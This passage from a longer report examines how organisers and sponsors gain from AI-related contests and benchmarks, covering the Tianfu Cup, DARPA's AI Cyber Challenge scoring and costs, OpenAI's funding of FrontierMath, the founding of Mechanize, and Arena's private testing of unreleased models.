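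VPN Central also puts the prize money at 1 million yuan (about $140,000), less than Zhao alone won in 2018. If the figure is right, either the entrants had other reasons to take part, such as status or an employer's orders, or hackers took their best attacks elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which without published results.

360 Digital Security Group, part of the company that employed Zhao, says its AI system has found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, the company says it found some of the flaws at the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2026) lists Microsoft Office and OpenClaw, a tool for building AI agents, among the affected products.

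The total comes from 360, which has a product to promote. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the system contributed to the company's top finish at a major Chinese contest, but that experts think it speeds up individual stages of the work. A human team with good AI tools could win without a system as independent as Anthropic's Mythos.

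Even so, the organiser can learn something more lasting from AI tools. An attack stops being useful soon after the manufacturer fixes the flaw, but a system that found one flaw can go on to find others. If 360's claims are roughly true, the Ministry of Public Security got a close look at one of China's best systems for finding flaws.

### How the American contest worked

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Entrants built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The semi-final in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, and DARPA announced the winners a year later at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

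Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final in *SoK*. They had access to the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly imitations of old ones, in copies of real open-source programs. One of the programs was curl, which a great many devices use to transfer data. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by curl's lead developer, examines the planted flaws. They existed only in the copies, so they put no curl users at risk. The systems could also earn points for real flaws nobody had planted.

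DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gave the largest rewards for work that would save a programmer the most time. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that made a program crash, up to 6 for a working repair and up to 1 for judging whether somebody else's bug report was genuine. It could also gain up to 7 points for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 for linking them wrongly. The value of crashes and repairs fell steadily from full marks at the start of a challenge to half marks at the deadline, so a repair submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points.

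DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. A system with half its submissions correct kept 94% of its points, but one with only a quarter correct kept 68%. Teams could afford some mistakes, but not a flood of guesses.

| Team | Final score | Money spent in the final | Share of repairs that were correct |
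|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 33% |

The accuracy rule moved Theori from second place to third and cut its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. Without the rule, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. Team Atlanta, whose researchers came from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million. All seven finalists had already received $2 million each for getting through the semi-final.

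### What the systems found and what it cost

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semi-final figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws, so early reports, such as Axios's, gave 77% and 61% for the final.

The number of real flaws also changed. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, gives 27. The fund coordinated reports to the affected projects, and its engineers reproduced all 27 flaws, but some didn't count as security problems. One project, for example, doesn't treat crashes during document processing as flaws because it warns users to expect them. Other developers had fixed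 the problem before the report arrived.

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, and contrasted this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The figure is hard to reproduce. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, excluding duplicates. DARPA may have counted the duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

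Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams repaired gives about $8,300 per flaw. That overestimates what one user would pay, because seven teams worked on the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct repair, which may be a fairer guide. That is still cheap compared with many skilled people's time, but more than 20 times DARPA's figure.

The tasks were also easier than they appear from the headline numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard fuzzer, a program that bombards software with varied inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. When they gave Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant, an input that triggered each flaw, it produced repairs for 53 that passed every automatic test. Experts who read those repairs rejected 20 of them. An organiser who relied on automatic tests alone would therefore have credited the assistant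 with 53 correct repairs instead of 33.

### What publication gave away

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required finalists to release their semi-final and final systems as open-source software within two weeks of the final. Software that a team already owned and commercial products such as the AI models were exempt. If a team refused, DARPA could release its system anyway. Four of the seven finalists released their systems on the day of the results, and all seven systems now appear in the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*.

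The finalists had to give DARPA the code of their semi-final systems as a condition of the 2024 prizes, but the public first saw it in August 2025. For about a year, DARPA could compare the seven leading designs while the teams could not share their methods with one another. The public release ended most of DARPA's advantage in knowing how the best systems worked.

The 35 teams that lost in the semi-final did not have to publish their work. They had each described their technical approach to DARPA when they registered, so DARPA knows which ideas they tried, but the public mostly doesn't. Finalists who trained their own AI models had to release them, but could choose to show the training data only to the organisers.

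Several rules limited what the organisers could do with this information. DARPA's employees could not enter, nor could the companies that had agreed to help, such as Anthropic and Microsoft. Judges had to declare conflicts of interest, and anyone who reviewed a submission had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. These rules would not stop DARPA from using what it learned to plan its next research programme, which is presumably part of the reason for running a contest.

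The real flaws needed more care than the code, because publishing them immediately would have helped attackers. The organisers and two outside groups reported them privately to the developers of each program and kept the details secret until there was a fix or a standard 90-day limit expired. For a while, people working for the Defense Department knew about unrepaired holes in widely used software, just as the Tianfu Cup's organisers had. Nothing suggests that they passed any to the NSA, and Woeste describes a process meant to get the flaws fixed, whereas the first known use of the Tianfu Cup's winning discovery was an attack.

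Publication also made the seven systems available to criminals and Chinese intelligence officers, who can download them as easily as a hospital can. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could give an advantage to attackers as well as defenders. DARPA accepted that risk because it wanted many programmers to use the systems.

The early results mostly support DARPA's choice. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw on average. Fuzzing Brain's system later found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and Woeste reports that developers had fixed 36 of them. These figures cover only the good uses, since anyone who attacks with the systems has no reason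 to report it.

### What DARPA kept

DARPA collected detailed logs of the final, including the questions each system sent to AI models and the answers it got back. In August 2025 it promised to release such data within weeks. The day after the results, Trail of Bits (2025) noted that competitors had not yet received all of their own data. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that DARPA had still not officially released the contest data. Their paper discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, so the wait had lasted at least eight months. The public archive offers the challenges and the scoring software but doesn't list the logs.

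In the meantime DARPA could decide who saw the data first. It chose a group led by members of Team Atlanta, which had won the contest, and the group then wrote the main study of it. To guard against bias, they sent their description of the systems to all seven teams, though only three had time to confirm it. They are also rather modest about Team Atlanta's victory. Their main conclusion is that most of the gap between the teams came from whose systems kept running, and they say that reliable use of standard techniques might have been enough for a place in the top three.

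The logs were of limited use because teams had uploaded only part of the data about their systems, and the organisers had designed the logging to keep score rather than explain failures. Even with full access, Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system had missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because it had crashed.

The AI companies may have learned something from the contest too. The systems sent them 1.9 million queries during the final, and about 94% of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies could have seen how seven expert teams got their models to find and repair flaws, but it is unknown whether they kept or studied the queries.

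DARPA influenced research without relying on secrecy. Its scoring guide openly described the scoring as a way to "direct the competition and competitors". A repair was worth three times as many points as a crash, and repairs accounted for about 42% of the finalists' points. If DARPA had reversed those values, seven strong teams would probably have spent two years building better attack tools.

Zhang and colleagues found that the rules also gave teams little reason to try open-source AI models, because commercial ones were less risky and the organisers were supplying the money. They suggest a separate competition for open models, which would be more useful to small software projects that can't afford commercial ones.

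### Contests as a way to find talent

Someone who watches a thousand people look for serious software flaws learns much more about who can find them than an employer who reads a thousand job applications. A contest's results are therefore valuable even if every flaw and every line of code becomes public, and the organiser usually knows more than the final ranking shows.

An employer who saw only the ranking in DARPA's contest could badly underestimate some teams' ability to find flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive in the early rounds and then stopped scoring, probably because one large program, Wireshark, produced about a terabyte of files that filled their disks. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. The organisers knew about these breakdowns and had dealt with the people involved for two years.

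DARPA listed finding talent among its aims. It wrote in its scoring guide that the final should "seed the next generation of software companies" and attract "bright new minds" to careers in AI and security. Team Atlanta's *ATLANTIS* (2025) adds that finalists would get help to commercialise their systems.

The clearest commercial result so far is at Theori, which existed before the final and now sells its contest system under the name Xint. DARPA has introduced finalists to companies that run critical infrastructure, but a Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five". Trail of Bits decided not to sell its system. It works on flaws in medical devices with the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes ARPA-H, the contest's co-organiser.

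The contest may also have helped Microsoft recruit. Several members of the winning team, including its leader, Taesoo Kim, gave Microsoft as an affiliation in the 2026 study. Microsoft had supplied computing credits and expert advice for the contest, so its staff had a chance to get to know the finalists. But the study doesn't say when or why the team members joined Microsoft, and any company could read the results in August 2025. Microsoft might well have hired them without the contest, since they were already established researchers.

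China uses contests to find people on a much larger scale. In October 2024 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reported finding 129 different hacking competitions in China since 2004. The sponsors included the army, the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. One police-sponsored contest, the Wangding Cup, drew more than 35,000 participants in one year. Few of them can be exceptional hackers, but a contest that large gives the police a good chance of noticing those who are, including students who haven't applied for a job yet.

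Some of the recruitment is done openly. China Daily described a 2025 contest in Beijing that attracted over 2,000 teams and sent 100 to the final. In the same week, 118 employers offered 5,161 security jobs at a recruitment fair. HKPC, a publicly funded body in Hong Kong, presented a 2026 contest in AI attack and defence as a way to "cultivate future talent". Banks and power companies need security staff too, so none of this is sinister in itself.

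The link between contests and espionage is harder to trace. *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024) discusses a report by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich that connects Chinese contests and bug bounties with the state's spying programmes. The report supports the idea that the government uses civilian hackers, but an intelligence agency's sponsorship of a contest does not show that any particular winner went to work for the agency. An agency might prefer to leave good hackers at private companies and benefit from their discoveries there.

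AI laboratories have begun to recruit this way too. In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf, in which entrants tried to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes, in at most ten minutes on eight powerful chips. OpenAI presented it as a way for young researchers to get noticed and said it planned to hire a small group that summer. Entrants posted their solutions on a public site, so rival laboratories could study the same leaderboard. OpenAI's main advantage was that it had invited entrants to leave their contact details, so it could approach the best of them first.

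## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from November 2024. The company owned the benchmark's questions and then announced a record score on it. Epoch AI, the non-profit research group that built FrontierMath, did not publicly disclose OpenAI's role until the day OpenAI announced the score. FrontierMath had no rule like the one in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which barred DARPA employees and the companies that helped DARPA from entering.

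### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned 300 original problems for the benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians worked on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, so a computer can mark the answer without anyone reading a proof.

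Epoch set out the terms of the deal in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and could see every question and all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test in-house whenever it liked, while Google and Anthropic could not.

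Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved. Epoch had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems.

### From the record to the apology

Epoch asked for permission to name its sponsor before the launch in November 2024, but did not receive it until OpenAI was about to announce a new model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored more than 2%. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

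The score was also hard to interpret. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of mathematical olympiads, which are contests for school students, so a model could in principle have scored 25% by solving only those. But o3 probably solved some harder problems too. Commenters on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that o3 had solved problems in all three of the benchmark's difficulty tiers. He also said that only about 10% of the problems Epoch had seen models solve came from the hardest tier.

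In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained on the discussion site LessWrong that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to the complaint most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. At least one contributor had thought from the start that OpenAI was probably the sponsor, and had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it. Others might have withdrawn if they had known.

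Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems". *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that he said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In a fuller and more self-critical statement a few days later, Epoch acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, so it could have given them a real choice without naming OpenAI.

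Besiroglu had also reassured readers that Epoch could verify OpenAI's results with a held-out set. Glazer then clarified that Epoch was still developing that set, as the forum user bruce pointed out. OpenAI had run the December test itself, on problems whose solutions it had, and Epoch could not independently check the score.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own results on 18 April, and that the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had originally stated.

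BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so the higher score isn't proof of exaggeration. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had also said at the time that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means giving the model much more computing power for each problem.

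Epoch offered three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power. OpenAI had also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 10% of 290 is 29. If nearly all of the original 180 were still among the 290, the released model would have scored only about 16% on the old set, even if all 29 of its correct answers were to old problems. Most of the remaining difference must come from the model, the software or the computing power.

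There is good evidence that the model had changed. ARC Prize had tested a pre-release version of o3 and, as quoted in *Nobody’s perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks*, called the released o3 "a different model" that used less computing power at every setting. Epoch's test therefore measured the model customers were getting, but it could not confirm or refute the December score because OpenAI never released the version that earned it.

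### Could OpenAI have trained on the problems?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, and there is some evidence against it. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not trained on any data derived from FrontierMath or aimed at it, and had downloaded the problems long after finalising o3's training data. His account is plausible because only about six weeks passed between the benchmark's launch and o3's record score, and because a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored far above 25%. Glazer also thought the result was genuine.

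OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems adds little assurance, because outsiders can't inspect its training data and a spoken promise is harder to enforce than a written one. Even an honest company can break such a promise by accident, for example if someone copies a file into the wrong folder.

Held-out solutions are a better protection, at least against accidents. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that they were no protection against cheating, because OpenAI would still see the questions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI could easily afford this, but it would have to cheat deliberately and trust the mathematicians to keep quiet, which is much less likely than carelessness.

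Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did test the released model three months later, though not the version that had set the record.

Epoch's later arrangement partly answers his objection. OpenAI commissioned a further set of 50 even harder problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems with different levels of secrecy:

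| Problems | Number | Can OpenAI see the questions? | Can it see the solutions? | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model heavily on the solutions, the model should have done much better on the shared problems than on the others. It did somewhat better on them in Tiers 1–3 and much worse in Tier 4. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

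These numbers rule out wholesale memorising but not a modest advantage. The lower tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so the true gap there could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 points in favour of the shared problems to 4 points in favour of the held-out ones. The held-out problems may also be easier. GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were held out.

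A fairer check would compare OpenAI's models on the same four groups with models from Google or Anthropic, which have no access to the solutions. If OpenAI's models had an unusually large advantage on the shared problems, its access would be the likely reason.

Independent testing offers limited protection here. A model that has memorised an answer will give it whoever runs the test. Whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model on the 20 secret Tier 4 questions, the questions also reach OpenAI's servers, as ARC Prize's semi-private tasks do. Epoch kept its questions from DeepSeek when testing DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model on another company's servers, which was possible because the model's weights are open.

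### Steering development without training

A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Developers try many methods on small or unfinished models and keep whichever work best, so they need tests hard enough to show a difference. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of a "process reward model", a program that grades each step of another model's reasoning. OpenAI could have used FrontierMath to find out whether such a grader worked on difficult mathematics, though the post does not claim that it did.

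One commenter replied that the advantage was small, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a private test of its own. That is a strong argument that access to FrontierMath did little to speed up OpenAI's research, but a weaker argument that it had little effect on the scores. A student can learn some mathematics by practising on old exams, but practising on this year's exam also makes the student's mark unfair to compare with everyone else's. If OpenAI picked its methods by how well they did on FrontierMath, its scores on that test would probably rise a little faster than its models' general ability.

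The promise not to train on the problems did not rule out using them to guide development. McAleese denied that too, saying that OpenAI had not used the data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". But his denial covered only those two models, and OpenAI has had access to the problems ever since.

The held-out set wouldn't reveal steering either, because a method that OpenAI chose for its success on the shared problems would probably also do well on similar held-out ones. Tests on unrelated mathematics are more informative, and they suggest OpenAI's strength is real. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The lead is small, but no company could have had the solutions in advance.

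### Choosing when to announce, and what

OpenAI could test a model privately and see the score before deciding whether and when to publish it, while a rival had to go through Epoch to have a model tested. Arena, a public ranking of AI models, raises a similar question about private testing. OpenAI could also choose which result to emphasise, and in December it emphasised the one that needed the most computing power. Four months later, Epoch published a score for the model that customers could use.

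OpenAI also benefited from controlling disclosure. For the benchmark's first six weeks, readers had no reason to doubt that FrontierMath was independent of the AI companies, which made the o3 result more impressive. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". That goes too far if the score was genuine, but he was right to ask what OpenAI had received in return for its funding.

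The promise and the held-out solutions could not have prevented any of this, because both concern how a model gets its score, not what the company does with it. Independent testing can help if it happens by launch. Epoch had early access to GPT-5.4 and ran its own tests before the release. That reduces OpenAI's control over the numbers, but it also means Epoch now learns the scores of unreleased models before the public does.

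### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. Its results pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and its report on GPT-5.4 gave the exact numbers. The project's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, says only that OpenAI supports the project.

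Epoch has also disclosed funding from another developer, xAI, which paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025 and supplied computing credits. Epoch did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it published a score of 2% on Tier 4, a poor result even allowing for connection errors that affected 8 of the 48 problems.

OpenAI has kept its exclusive access to the older problems. Secrecy also meant that few outsiders could check the problems for mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, released on 12 June, which fixed 135 problems and removed 12. Earlier scores, including o3's, are therefore less exact than they looked, and many were probably too low.

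The errors could help detect whether a model was trained on the solutions. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the old answer key was probably trained on that key, unless the mistake is one that anybody might make. Epoch doesn't mention such a check in its list of changes.

By then the number of problems that no model could solve was falling quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, both before the corrections. On 12 September 2026 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. This means that AI models have between them solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, not that one model has solved them all in a single run.

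Epoch's newer benchmarks avoid much of the trouble over ownership by using unsolved problems, so a sponsor can't obtain the solutions early. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians propose questions for the "Open Problems" set that have resisted serious attempts, and that a computer must be able to verify any solution. The Erdős set uses problems from a public website and requires a proof that a computer can check.

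Such tests also make selective announcements easier to spot. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies announce the open problems their models solve but not the ones they fail on. Their benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance and gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem. A company can still spend far more in private and announce only its successes, but readers can compare those announcements with the benchmark's results.

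### Mechanize: from measuring AI to automating work

Within days of Epoch's o3 test in April 2025, Besiroglu announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company aims to automate all human work. It builds benchmarks, training data and simulated workplaces where AI models can practise jobs such as software engineering.

The founders had spent years studying how fast AI was improving and what it still couldn't do, which is useful knowledge for a business that sells practice material for AI. Besiroglu had also helped run a project in which an AI company paid for hard problems with answers a computer could check, and training environments need much the same thing. Nothing suggests that the founders took confidential problems or scores with them. Epoch publishes most of its research, so a competitor could have learned much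 of what they knew by reading it, but not what they had learned from dealing with the laboratories.

Critics objected mainly to the company's purpose. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and said his plan was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Others feared for Epoch's reputation. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) quoted the sarcastic reaction of one of Epoch's directors, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday".

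In a New York Times interview quoted in *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, Besiroglu said that the founders wanted a fully automated economy and hoped to "make that happen as fast as possible". They thought it could take 10 to 30 years. He and Elmore therefore agree on the company's aim but disagree about whether achieving it would be good for the world.

Barnett had already left Epoch when the new business was announced, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". They would have spent that time working for an organisation that tests AI models while preparing to run a business whose likely customers make such models. Epoch could have dealt with this conflict of interest by keeping them away from unreleased models and confidential test results until they left.

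## Arena, a public ranking that tests unreleased models

Arena is a free website that ranks AI models by public vote. Its users ask the questions and judge the answers, so it has no answer key that a sponsor could buy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quote its rankings when they launch a model. Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Developers also test models on it before release, so Arena's staff can see how competing companies' unreleased models compare. Since September 2025, Arena has sold more detailed testing to the same companies.

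### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets two answers, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both and then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers. Arena chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors can't pick a model just because its name is famous (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

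Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport, which finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. The blogger realcwl describes the scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, as on CAISI's. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then, leaving ties aside, A should win this share of their battles:

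1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25) = 1/1.56, or 64%. A 20-point lead gives only 53%. Hardly any user would notice that advantage, but it can still move a model up several places.

The rating measures which answers people like. A friendly and nicely formatted wrong answer can win if the voter doesn't know the subject.

### Models under code names

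Some of the models on Arena are unreleased and appear under code names, such as "summit", which Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)* identifies as GPT-5. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the platform gives an unreleased model an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the developer the results privately and removes the model. It also gives the developer the users' conversations to help improve the model.

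Every battle includes at least one public model, so two unreleased models are never compared directly. Arena can still rank them against each other because both are compared with the same public models. It guarantees that at least 20% of battles are between two public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80%.

Arena's staff therefore know which company is behind each code name, how good the model is and what people ask it. They can probably make a fair guess at the release date too, since a developer that stops sending new versions has presumably chosen one. Outsiders see the code name after they vote, and a patient user can notice a strong new model and guess whose it is, but from a few dozen votes rather than the thousands Arena has.

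### The 27 variants from Meta

Arena's private testing became controversial in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues published an audit of it, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also scraped about 5,800 battles from the site to find out which unreleased models were taking part.

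The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025 alone, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main site from January to March. They found none from university laboratories. A developer could test many variants, release the one voters liked best and keep the other scores secret.

Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Cohere, a company that competes with Meta and Google and has entered its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and wrote that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. They had a motive to find unfairness, but much of their data is public, so others can check it.

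In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its public Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had released a different version for download, which Arena then added to the ranking.

### How much luck can add

Suppose Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good. Their scores would still have differed, because each was based on a limited number of votes. If the typical error (one standard deviation) were 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores would on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true value, and Meta could have gained those points without improving anything.

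An error of 10 points is realistic. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, the error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 10 points at 1,200 votes. The average boost to the best score then depends on how many variants a developer tests and how many votes each one gets:

| Equally good variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
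| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise, since the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from the noise.

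The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues wrote that testing 10 variants could add about 100 points, though elsewhere in the paper they put the gain from 20 variants at about 50. Both figures come from simulations. Arena objected that the boost depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had chosen to simulate, and calculated a boost of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that case, but ties reduce the error, which could account for the difference. If the variants are equally good, Arena's estimate is much closer to the truth.

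Real variants aren't equally good, though. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version probably gets the one that Arena's users prefer. Arena called this a good thing, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. But it puts a rival who could enter only one version at a disadvantage. If every developer tested 27 variants, they would all gain about the same from luck and the ranking would hardly change.

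### What the users' questions are worth

Each private variant also brings its developer more data. Arena's users write new questions every day, so the old ones are less useful for cheating than ARC Prize's or Epoch's would be, but they help a developer predict what voters will ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received 62.8%, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit laboratories. Some models appeared more often than others. On its busiest day, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

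Arena disputed the study's figures for open models, saying they had 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% the researchers reported. Most of the gap comes from which models are counted as open. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers publish everything needed to rebuild them. The study counts open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.5%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and that these tend to come from the largest companies.

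To measure how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, differing only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data (0%, 30% or 70%). They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
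|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising a model's win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points on Arena's rating scale, ten times what a developer would gain by luck from testing 27 variants and picking the best. Scores on MMLU didn't rise, so the models had become better at pleasing Arena's users without becoming more knowledgeable.

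Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the site. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. Still, 200 points is probably far too high an estimate for a leading developer, because a company with millions of users already knows much of what people ask. The study also doesn't show that any developer trained on the data, though one that didn't could still have used it to decide what other training material to collect.

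### What Arena changed

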